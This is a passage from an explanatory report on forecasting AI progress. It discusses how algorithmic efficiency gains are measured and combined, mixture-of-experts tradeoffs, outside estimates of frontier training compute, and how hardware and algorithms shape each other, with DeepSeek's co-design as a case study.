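| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of updates | under 1.05 |

The efficiency gains from separate improvements do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reversed four of the improvements made since 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers suggest that components suit the network around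 them, so removing one from a modern design does more damage than its absence did in an older design. A forecaster who multiplied gains from separate papers would therefore tend to overestimate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues also include three improvements that are hard to test in small models, using estimates from other research. These are gains of about 2x from mixture of experts, 3x from better data and 1.6x from better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying them by the measured 7.9x gives a total of about 76x, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000x figure.

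They attribute most of the gap to improvements that grow with scale. The retro and modern transformers had almost equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. Even if that difference is real, it would only make the gain between them about 1.8 times as large over six orders of magnitude of compute. The LSTM's exponent was much lower. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and split the total gain over the LSTM into three factors:

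352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (other changes) ≈ 3,360

Rebalancing changes how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. Kaplan's 2020 study recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, whereas the 2022 Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice becomes less efficient as scale increases, so the gain from rebalancing grows, even though neither the architecture nor the exponent of its scaling law changes.

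The estimate of 3,360 extrapolates across almost five orders of magnitude. If Gundlach and colleagues hold performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value and change the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent either way, the estimate ranges from 485 to 35,860. They also found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning could reduce the transformer's advantage. An independent 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but other studies found that architecture had little effect on the exponents.

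The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations could explain it, but the 22,000 estimate may also be wrong. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that biases in which models researchers observe could make that estimate about ten times too high, which would be enough to eliminate the gap.

### Mixture of experts

A FLOP count is least informative for mixture-of-experts models, because the number of operations per token depends on the active parameters (those used for that token), while the memory needed depends on all the parameters. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but performs about as many operations per token as a dense model with 32 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the dense model.

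The results of Tay and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what the extra parameters achieve. One of their ten families was the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design. Its Base version had 2 billion parameters, nine times as many as the ordinary Base transformer, and used 11 per cent more FLOP per pass. Interpolating between the sizes of ordinary transformer they trained gives these exchange rates:

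| Switch Transformer | FLOP per pass | Loss | Ordinary transformer's FLOP for the same loss | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.25 | 2.01 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Small | 4.63 | 1.85 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Base | 12.7 | 1.66 | 23 | 1.8 |
| Large | 23.0 | 1.56 | 44 | 1.9 |
| XL | 43.3 | 1.62 | 32 | 0.7 |

The gain rises with model size up to the Large version, where it approaches 2, the figure Gundlach and colleagues took from later studies. The XL version does not follow this trend, but Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled it badly and that it does not show what the design can do. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant, though they note that it might grow with scale under newer methods for choosing the number of experts.

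The XL version also ran slowly for its FLOP count. It needed about a third fewer operations per pass than the ordinary XL transformer, but on the same 16 chips it completed only 0.8 training steps per second, compared with the ordinary model's 1.3. It therefore did useful arithmetic at about 42 per cent of the ordinary model's rate. At the Base size, the two designs performed almost the same number of operations per second.

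The hidden cost can be larger when a model generates text, and it depends on the number of users. Suppose that Kimi K2.6 is as good as a dense model trained on the same text with twice the FLOP, which would have 64 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the dense model's weights take up 32 gigabytes and fit on one H100, while Kimi's need at least seven. If both run on a GB200 rack, and we ignore the users' caches, the comparison changes twice as the number of users grows:

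- With one user, the rack only has to load the experts that the token needs. It reads 16 gigabytes per token for Kimi and 32 for the dense model, so Kimi is faster.
- With many hundreds of users, their tokens need nearly all the experts. The rack reads 500 gigabytes per step for Kimi, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the dense model can be several times faster.
- Above about 4,900 users, the dense model's arithmetic takes longer than 0.87 milliseconds, and Kimi is faster again. Its full twofold advantage appears only at about 9,800 users.

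The exchange rate of 2 in this example is correct for training FLOP, but a forecaster could not use it to predict the cost of running the model without knowing its total parameters and the number of users. Cotra's preference for FLOP over parameter counts makes sense for estimating arithmetic, but the unused parameters still take up memory.

Some other improvements also shift computation from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional models to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models need far more computation per answer, which a training multiplier doesn't include.

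### When a single multiplier works

Effective compute combines all these differences into one factor. A forecaster chooses a reference algorithm, estimates how many FLOP that algorithm would need to match a new model, and treats that total as the new model's effective compute. If the new model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the reference algorithm would need 10²⁵ to match it, the new model's effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP.

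This conversion is sound only near the scale at which researchers measured the gain, unless the two algorithms have equal exponents. Someone who measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP and applied it at 10²² would use a factor of 7 instead of 340. In Cotra's model, an error of that size would move the forecast date by more than four years.

Unequal exponents also make the measured rate of progress depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with the same algorithms but compute budgets that grow about 4.1-fold a year, matching those of notable models. Relative to an LSTM, their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year without any new algorithms, because the gap widens as budgets grow. Relative to a dense transformer, their advantage stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress is zero.

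The bias is smaller if the reference algorithm is recent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the gain is a factor of about 3.3. Now suppose the company also uses the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5.

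The larger of the two numbers suits forecasts in which training budgets keep growing at the same pace, and the smaller suits forecasts in which they stay flat. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Budgets change little in that time, so the two methods would give similar numbers.

A multiplier also needs a measure of performance that covers what the forecaster cares about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on practical tests instead of loss. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so no single one can cover a long period. They therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

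score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. Every model has one capability, while each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it scores 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

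Epoch AI combines this scale with data on each model's training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that developers can reach a given capability with about a sixth of the FLOP one year later. At that rate, efficiency doubles in less than five months, whereas Cotra assumed two to three years.

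The sixfold figure is an average over different skills. Claude models beat the fitted scale's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and some fell short of them on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Each developer's algorithms would therefore have a different multiplier for programming than for images. The estimate also cannot separate new ideas from older ones that became more valuable as training runs grew, so it may overstate what better algorithms would achieve if compute stayed constant.

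### Algorithms and compute at the frontier

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it before they can work out how efficient a model's algorithms are. Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 statement that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Anthropic's figure for most of the Claude models released in 2026 is less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that this includes both pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the later stages of training.

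Independent estimates also give algorithms the larger share, though by a smaller margin than "dominated" might suggest. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and frontier training compute grows fivefold, as Epoch AI estimates, effective compute grows thirtyfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 53 per cent of that growth. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess of 60 to 80 per cent for algorithms' share of overall AI progress.

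Kaplan's data also show that comparing models by pretraining loss can miss differences in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Much of the difference in scores comes from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards models for successful answers. An exchange rate based on pretraining loss would treat the three Sonnet models as equal and rank GPT-4.5 above o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the companies measured loss on different data and that the index scores came from different test configurations. The difference in data does not affect comparisons between models from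 the same company.

Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress behind a model's lower FLOP total therefore depended on compute the company used elsewhere.

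Efficiency can also differ between companies at the same time. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that it cannot see their data. If he is right, a forecaster who applies one multiplier to the whole industry would underestimate Anthropic's effective compute and overestimate its rivals'.

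Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Before Anthropic's disclosure, he had guessed the compute behind its Opus 4 models from the prices and hardware of the time. Afterwards he revised several assumptions at once:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
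| Training FLOP by the 6ND rule | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Size of cluster, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The FLOP total fell to about a quarter, but the number of chips only halved, because an H100 performs half as many operations per second in BF16 as in FP8. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and Anthropic has not published the models' sizes.

Errors like this carry over into estimates of algorithmic progress. If outsiders overestimate a model's training compute fourfold, they underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by the same factor. If the error stays constant from one generation to the next, it doesn't change the measured growth rate of efficiency. But if outsiders overestimate compute by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, they credit too much of the improvement to compute and underestimate how fast efficiency has grown.

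## How hardware and algorithms shape each other

The architectures that researchers compare by loss and FLOP all ran well enough on existing chips for someone to train them at several sizes. Ideas that run badly seldom get that far, however much they might achieve per operation. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

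Co-design means deliberately designing algorithms and hardware to fit each other. Engineers look for where an algorithm and a chip fit badly, then change one or both. The hardware lottery can happen without any such intention, because existing chips, often built for other purposes or older algorithms, make some ideas easier to try than others. Co-design can still lead to another hardware lottery. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that it may lock in what is merely expedient, since the next idea will have to run on chips built around today's models.

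### Three cases from the history of computing

Charles Babbage designed his analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer, in 1837 but never completed it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered ideas such as the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, when electronics made them practical. Hooker presents this as an early hardware lottery. The case shows that a sound idea can fail for lack of hardware and then be lost, but it is not an example of one design beating another because it suited the available hardware better.

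Neural networks fit the definition more closely. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, to train convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The field accepted deep networks only about two decades later. Ordinary processors (CPUs) handle varied instructions well, but they were poor at the large matrix multiplications that these networks need. Meanwhile, most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules of logic, and the popular languages LISP and Prolog suited those methods. Several of the period's specialised parallel machines were also designed for logic programming.

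GPUs were developed for graphics but turned out to be good at matrix multiplication. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. This is the best of the three cases because the idea eventually succeeded, so we know it was good. We are less sure how much of the delay was due to hardware, since large collections of labelled images also appeared only in the late 2000s.

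The third case is capsule networks, introduced in 2017. They recognise images using small groups of neurons that represent the parts of an object and how they are arranged. They run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) traced the problem largely to software. GPUs and TPUs need carefully tuned programs, called kernels, and engineers had written good ones only for a small set of common operations. The fastest way to run a capsule layer was to build it from those operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

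Tools that generate new kernels automatically were not a reliable substitute. In one test on an ordinary convolution, the generated kernel was eight times slower than it should have been, even after an hour's search. But Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used such a tool to write kernels for parts of a capsule network and made training 2.2 times as fast on the same kind of chip.

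Capsule networks show that an unusual idea is hard to test, but they don't show that this one was better than the alternatives. Hooker takes no position on their merits, and she acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her historical cases are also a biased sample, because we hear about neglected ideas mainly when somebody later makes them work.

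### Moving software between chips

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, measured one drawback of departing from common combinations of hardware and software. It tested whether functions from three popular AI libraries would run on both a GPU (Nvidia's T4) and a TPU (Google's v3-8). The libraries were TensorFlow and JAX, both from Google, and PyTorch, which originated at Meta.

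To choose the functions, they counted how often each one appeared in about 22 million Python files. From each library they took the 20 most-used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the frequency ranking. Removing duplicates and functions without a suitable test left 63 to 65 per library. They adapted the libraries' own tests, forced each to run on a single device, and averaged the times of three runs.

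| Library | Functions that passed every test on the GPU | Functions that passed every test on the TPU | Working functions that were slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% | 100% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% | 8% |

Of PyTorch's 20 most popular functions, 46 per cent failed at least partly on the TPU, compared with 44 per cent of the whole sample. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both the GPU and the TPU, 81 per cent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long.

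The contrast between PyTorch and JAX on the same TPU is the most informative result. Google built JAX with the TPU's compiler in mind, whereas PyTorch's developers added TPU support later through a separate library. Most failures therefore came from missing software rather than a limit of the chip, most commonly because nobody had implemented the operation for that device. About a fifth of the TensorFlow and PyTorch failures on the TPU came from rounding, because TPUs use BF16 where the tests expected more precision.

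The slowdowns are weak evidence about large training runs. The tests lasted only fractions of a second, so fixed delays for moving data and compiling programs made up much of the time. A convolution, which does a lot of arithmetic, took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU. The library versions are also several years old. A company that spends months training one model can justify writing good kernels for the few dozen operations it uses. Slow operations mainly hold back researchers who want to try something new for a week.

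### A weak claim and a strong claim

Arguments about the hardware lottery often mix two claims. The weak claim is that hardware affects which ideas researchers explore first. Supporting it requires evidence that ideas are more popular when they suit existing chips, for example that interest in an idea rises when suitable hardware appears. The history of neural networks provides such evidence, and Mince and colleagues' measurements show how the effect could work.

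The strong claim is that better ideas exist today whose advantage current chips prevent us from seeing. Testing it requires separating two quantities:

training time = operations needed ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak reached)

Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the operations of a transformer but reaches only 2 per cent of a GPU's peak speed, compared with the transformer's 40 per cent. It would take twice as long to train, so most researchers would drop it. But it would train ten times as fast as the transformer on a chip with the same peak speed where it also reached 40 per cent. To establish the strong claim, someone has to show that the saving in operations is real and persists as models grow, and that a chip that runs the design efficiently is physically possible, neither of which follows from a slow result on a GPU.

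#### Unstructured sparsity

Researchers can set many of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. If 90 per cent are zero, nine tenths of the multiplications are unnecessary. Accuracy falls least when the zeros can be anywhere, which is called unstructured sparsity. But a GPU's matrix units work on whole blocks of numbers. If the zeros are scattered at random, the chance that a block of 16 by 16 weights is all zeros is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion, so the GPU can skip almost no blocks.

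In 2020, Hooker thought it reasonable to predict that the next few generations of chips or specialised kernels would correct this bias. Nvidia had already released the A100, which supports a regular pattern of two zeros in every four neighbouring weights. But according to Patel and Singh, general-purpose hardware still exploits irregular patterns poorly. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes software that relies on special storage formats, as well as a series of proposed changes to GPU hardware. One program it reviews uses dense 16-by-16 blocks, even though this wastes arithmetic.

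This history supports the weak claim, since chip makers adopted the kind of sparsity that suits their circuits, but it is poor evidence for the strong one. Sparsity was well known and widely considered useful, so the slow progress suggests that irregular patterns are inefficient on any chip. Some of the overhead is unavoidable, because the chip needs a record of where the nonzero weights are. The simplest record takes one bit for every weight, including the zeros. If 90 per cent of the weights are zero, storage falls to 16 per cent of the original with 16-bit weights, but only to 35 per cent with 4-bit weights. Shorter number formats have therefore reduced the advantage of sparsity.

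Mixture-of-experts models get much of the benefit of sparsity in a form that GPUs can run efficiently. They skip whole blocks of weights for each token and use ordinary dense multiplication within the remaining blocks.

#### Spiking networks

In a spiking network, neurons are inactive most of the time and communicate through brief pulses, as they do in the brain. When a neuron receives a pulse, it adds the weight of that connection to a running total, without multiplying. Neuromorphic chips imitate this and compute only when a pulse arrives. If 2 per cent of neurons fire at a given moment, such a chip can skip about 98 per cent of the additions, while a GPU running the same network as a dense matrix multiplication still performs all of them.

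*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes from this contrast that the hardware lottery changed which ideas could become cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, but did not prove that the alternatives to the transformer were superior. Patel and Singh consider neuromorphic computing promising but not ready for production at frontier scale. There is not yet a comparison like the one between LSTMs and transformers, with spiking networks trained at several sizes to show how their loss falls as they perform more computation, so the strong claim is untested for spiking networks.

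A FLOP count would be a bad unit for that comparison, because it ignores the difference between an addition and a multiplication. Tsetlin machines are a more extreme example. They learn rules built from logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, so training one takes hardly any FLOP, even though it keeps a chip busy for hours. *FastOmniTMAE* (2026) reports that a version of this method ran efficiently on CPUs but performed poorly compared with deep learning on Nvidia's H100 system, whose circuits are mostly built to multiply and add floating-point numbers.

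#### Mamba

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is an alternative to attention. It carries a running summary (the state) from token to token, as an LSTM does. In simplified form:

new state = a × old state + contribution of the new token

The factor a depends on the token and determines how quickly the model forgets. In the original Mamba, each number in the state had its own factor, so the software had to compute the updates with the GPU's general arithmetic units. On an A100, these units peak at about 19 × 10¹² FLOP/s, compared with 312 × 10¹² for 16-bit matrix multiplication.

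In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, in which groups of numbers in the state share a single factor. Software can therefore take the factor out of the sums that relate the tokens in a stretch of text, leaving an ordinary matrix multiplication. The new layer ran two to eight times as fast as the original Mamba layer. Dao and Gu gave up some of this speed to enlarge the state from 16 numbers per channel to 64 or more, and their models performed at least as well as the originals.

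Hardware clearly influenced the mathematics here, as the weak claim predicts, although this co-design changed only the algorithm and not the chips. The case also limits how much the strong claim can explain. Mamba's inventors could show its promise on a GPU despite the poor fit, and then found a version that fitted better with little sacrifice. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, name Mamba-2 among the promising ways to avoid the growing resources attention needs for long texts. Nvidia has since used Mamba-2 layers, alongside some attention layers, in its Nemotron 3 models.

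### Whether good ideas attract their own hardware

One reply is that if an idea is useful enough, somebody should eventually build chips for it. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind discuss this reply in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today and connect it with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", his observation that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the long run. On this view, deep learning won on merit, and concentrating on one kind of hardware speeds up progress for everyone.

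The history of neural networks partly supports the reply. GPUs suited neural networks by accident, but Google then built TPUs for them and Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs. A large technology company with strong evidence for a new idea could also pay for a chip designed for it. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, over two to three years. According to Patel and Singh, the five largest technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025. Hooker's higher figure is 0.02 per cent of that, so the cost would still be a small share even if a leading chip now costs many times more to design.

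Evidence for a new kind of hardware is hard to get. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a vicious circle in which nobody uses such hardware because it has no support, and it has no support because nobody uses it. Researchers have to demonstrate an idea on existing chips before anyone will fund a new one. That is feasible if the advantage already appears in small models, as it did with Mamba, but much harder if it appears only at scale. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, the transformer overtakes the LSTM at about 10¹³ FLOP. If they had crossed at 10²³ FLOP instead, and transformers had run at a hundredth of the speed they reach on GPUs, testing them would have been too expensive for almost anyone.

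The reply is therefore stronger against the claim that good ideas stay hidden forever than against the claim that they are delayed. A forecaster trying to name a year cares mainly about the delay. It could be shorter now because investors have much more money than in the 1990s, or longer because a new idea has to compete with a heavily optimised incumbent. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still account for about 80 per cent of revenue from AI accelerators.

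### How DeepSeek fitted a model to its chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described an unusually complete example of co-design. DeepSeek (2024) trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules. The two chips do AI arithmetic at the same speed, so a FLOP count would not distinguish them. But the links between H800s in the same machine carry a total of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Because DeepSeek's engineers could not change the chip, they adapted the model and the training software to it.

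Tensor parallelism needs fast links between GPUs, so DeepSeek avoided it when training V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes 250 billion FLOP per token, about a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

This choice meant that tokens had to travel to experts on other machines. Each layer has 256 experts to choose from, spread over eight machines, and each token uses eight of them. If the experts were chosen at random, a token would need experts on 5.3 machines on average and eight at worst. DeepSeek therefore designed the model to choose each token's experts from at most four machines. The token's data crosses the slow network once per machine, and faster links inside the machine then carry it to the right GPUs. DeepSeek calculated that a token could use up to 13 experts with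 the same communication overhead.

Even so, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that overlaps two batches of work, so that the GPUs compute on one while exchanging data for the other. Managing this traffic occupied up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing cores (15 per cent), so those cores were unavailable for the model's arithmetic.

The engineers also wanted to double the speed of matrix multiplication by using FP8. But these chips keep the running totals in FP8 multiplication to only about 14 bits. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused a maximum error of almost 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial totals to more precise units after every 128 products, and applies separate scale factors for small groups of numbers at the same point. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25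 per cent of the loss from BF16 training.

The team designed, then dropped, a logarithmic number format for sending signals between chips. In tests on models with around 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave more accurate training than FP8, and a 10-bit version was about as good as BF16. But converting numbers into and out of the format needs logarithms and exponentials, which GPUs compute slowly, and this could add 50 to 100 per cent to the communication work. Zhao and colleagues report that they dropped the format for this reason. This is rare direct evidence for the strong claim, because the same team measured the format's merit separately from the extra work it created on the chip. However, it concerns only one component, and the potential gain is modest.

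DeepSeek's full training run took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Zhao and colleagues report 39 per cent utilisation, counting only strictly necessary attention operations. That is slightly below the 41 per cent Meta achieved for Llama 3.1 with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and faster links. Both figures are relative to the 16-bit peak, so DeepSeek's already includes the benefit of FP8. FP8's extra speed helped offset the communication overhead from the mixture-of-experts design and the slower links.

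### From the model back to the chip

Co-design also involves changing the hardware. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers for more precise running totals, built-in support for scaling small groups of numbers, and separate circuits to handle communication. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as those in the GB200 racks, support scaling in small groups. Nvidia had announced this feature before the V3 report appeared, so DeepSeek did not cause it. Model designers and chip designers had reached similar solutions to the same problem.

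DeepSeek has continued in this direction with V4, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) describes how training prepares the model for FP4 and how DeepSeek's software overlaps expert traffic with computation in finer steps. The newsletter article *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company tested the software on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and concludes that DeepSeek increasingly influences what hardware makers build.

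Huawei's 4-bit number format, HiFloat4, closely matches the basic arithmetic unit of its Ascend chips. The unit multiplies 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds up the results in one step. HiFloat4 also groups numbers in blocks of 64, so each step needs one main scale factor. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and would need four per step. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the match saves about 10 per cent of power, but does not measure power or speed itself.

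A model designed for one chip can run inefficiently on another. DeepSeek stores the expert weights of V4-Flash, a smaller version of V4, in FP4. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running it on older AMD chips that have no FP4 arithmetic, so the software has to unpack the weights and apply their scale factors before each multiplication. FP4 still saves memory, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic on these chips, and the unpacking adds work.

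*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong et al., 2026), a research agenda from academia and industry, identifies a basic obstacle to designing hardware and algorithms together: AI methods change within months, while hardware takes years to develop. Chip designers have to guess which algorithms will matter when their chips ship. Hooker notes that a chip is economically viable only if its intended use lasts more than about three years, so designers favour operations that seem certain to remain in demand, above all matrix multiplication.

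### Chips that depart from the GPU

Some companies build chips that are faster but have narrower uses. Groq's chips hold a model's weights entirely in on-chip SRAM instead of streaming them from HBM. Cerebras goes further by using almost a whole silicon wafer as one processor, rather than cutting it into dozens of separate chips as chip makers normally do. This larger processor has far more room for SRAM, and data can travel between its 900,000 cores without leaving the silicon.

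The makers' specifications for 16-bit arithmetic show how differently these chips balance computation and memory:

| | Nvidia H100 | Groq LPU (first generation) | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 0.19 × 10¹⁵ | 125 × 10¹⁵ |
| Main memory for weights | 80 GB (HBM) | 0.23 GB (SRAM) | 44 GB (SRAM) |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 3.35 TB/s | 80 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Ridge point | 295 FLOP per byte | 2.4 FLOP per byte | 6 FLOP per byte |
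| Highest utilisation in decode for one user | 0.3% | 43% | 17% |
| Chips needed to hold a 70-billion-parameter model | 2 | 609 | 4 |

The last three rows are calculated from the specifications. When a dense model generates text for one user, it performs about 1 FLOP per byte of 16-bit weights. At that ratio, a FLOP/s of Groq's peak is worth about 125 times as much as one of the H100's. In training or prefill, where the arithmetic units are the bottleneck on both chips, the two would be worth roughly the same, so no single conversion factor between the chips could cover both uses.

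Chips that rely on SRAM for high bandwidth have less memory capacity, because SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte than HBM. A model that fits on two H100s therefore needs hundreds of Groq's chips, which have to exchange data at every step. Such a system makes economic sense if many users share it or if customers pay extra for fast answers. Patel and Singh conclude that no architecture is best for every workload. GPUs remain the main choice for training, while specialised chips do well where many people use a stable model.

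The most specialized chips have the weights of one trained model built into their circuits. The start-up Taalas presented such a chip in 2026 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Because each circuit always multiplies by the same number, the chip does not have to fetch weights, which removes the largest source of memory traffic in small-batch decode, though it still needs memory for users' caches. Such a chip cannot help to train or run a different network, however many operations it can perform.

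The buyer of a hard-wired chip bets that its model will stay useful long enough to repay the cost. That is plausible for translation or speech, where an older model may be good enough for years, but less so at the frontier, where developers replace their models every few months. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg instead recommend adding more general abilities to successful specialised chips, so that they stay useful for ideas nobody has had yet. Their main example is the GPU. Nvidia made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientific work, and neural networks later benefited.

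### Requirements measured on one pairing

An estimate of required FLOP depends on the combination of algorithm and chip. Cotra based her scaling assumptions on networks that researchers had chosen partly because they ran fast on GPUs and TPUs. Those researchers were trying to save time and money, and few were looking for the design that needs the fewest operations. Some deliberately used more operations, as with FlashAttention.

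New pairings of hardware and algorithms could therefore raise or lower the number of FLOP required. A chip that handled sparsity well might halve the number of operations, while one with very cheap low-precision arithmetic might make it worth using ten times as many. The effect on cost is easier to predict, because developers can keep using the old pairing and will normally adopt a new one only if it is cheaper or better. A forecast that ignores new pairings will therefore tend to predict too late a date. In Cotra's model, a pairing that made training ten times cheaper would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

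Trends in algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar already reflect some of this effect. Some algorithmic gains came from designs that fit GPUs better, and some hardware gains came from chips built for neural networks. Projecting both trends forward assumes that co-design will keep producing gains at the same rate. It does not account for a sudden change, such as a successful neuromorphic chip, or for a slowdown if the easiest matches between algorithms and hardware have already been made.

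Some features of a model also remain after the hardware that made them necessary has been replaced. DeepSeek limited each of V3's tokens to four machines because it had spread 64 GPUs over eight machines with slow connections. A GB200 rack would connect all 64 with fast links. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending data to and from experts would by itself limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user on a network like the H800's, and to about 1,200 with a GB200 rack's links. These limits are theoretical, but the model and its FLOP count are the same in both cases.

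Estimates based on the brain start from a very different pairing of hardware and algorithm. Hooker points out that human intelligence is inseparable from the tissue it runs on, a network of about 85 billion neurons that uses roughly as much power as an electric shaver. The brain's methods presumably suit hardware that is slow, sparse and energy-efficient. An algorithm designed for GPUs might need many more or many fewer operations to do the same tasks, and we cannot tell which by measuring the brain's activity.

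### Counting the same gain twice

Co-design also makes it difficult to divide progress between hardware and algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a model to a fixed level of ability, using either an old or a new chip at the same price, and either an old or a new algorithm. With made-up numbers, the training times are:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 120 days | 100 days |
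| New chip | 80 days | 40 days |

Together, the new chip and new algorithm cut the time from 120 days to 40, a factor of 3. Suppose a hardware analyst tests both chips with the new algorithm and finds that the new chip cuts the time from 100 days to 40, a factor of 2.5. An algorithms analyst tests both algorithms on the new chip and finds that the new algorithm cuts the time from 80 days to 40, a factor of 2. Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster who multiplies them gets a factor of 5 instead of 3, because the product counts twice the benefit of the new chip and new algorithm working well together.

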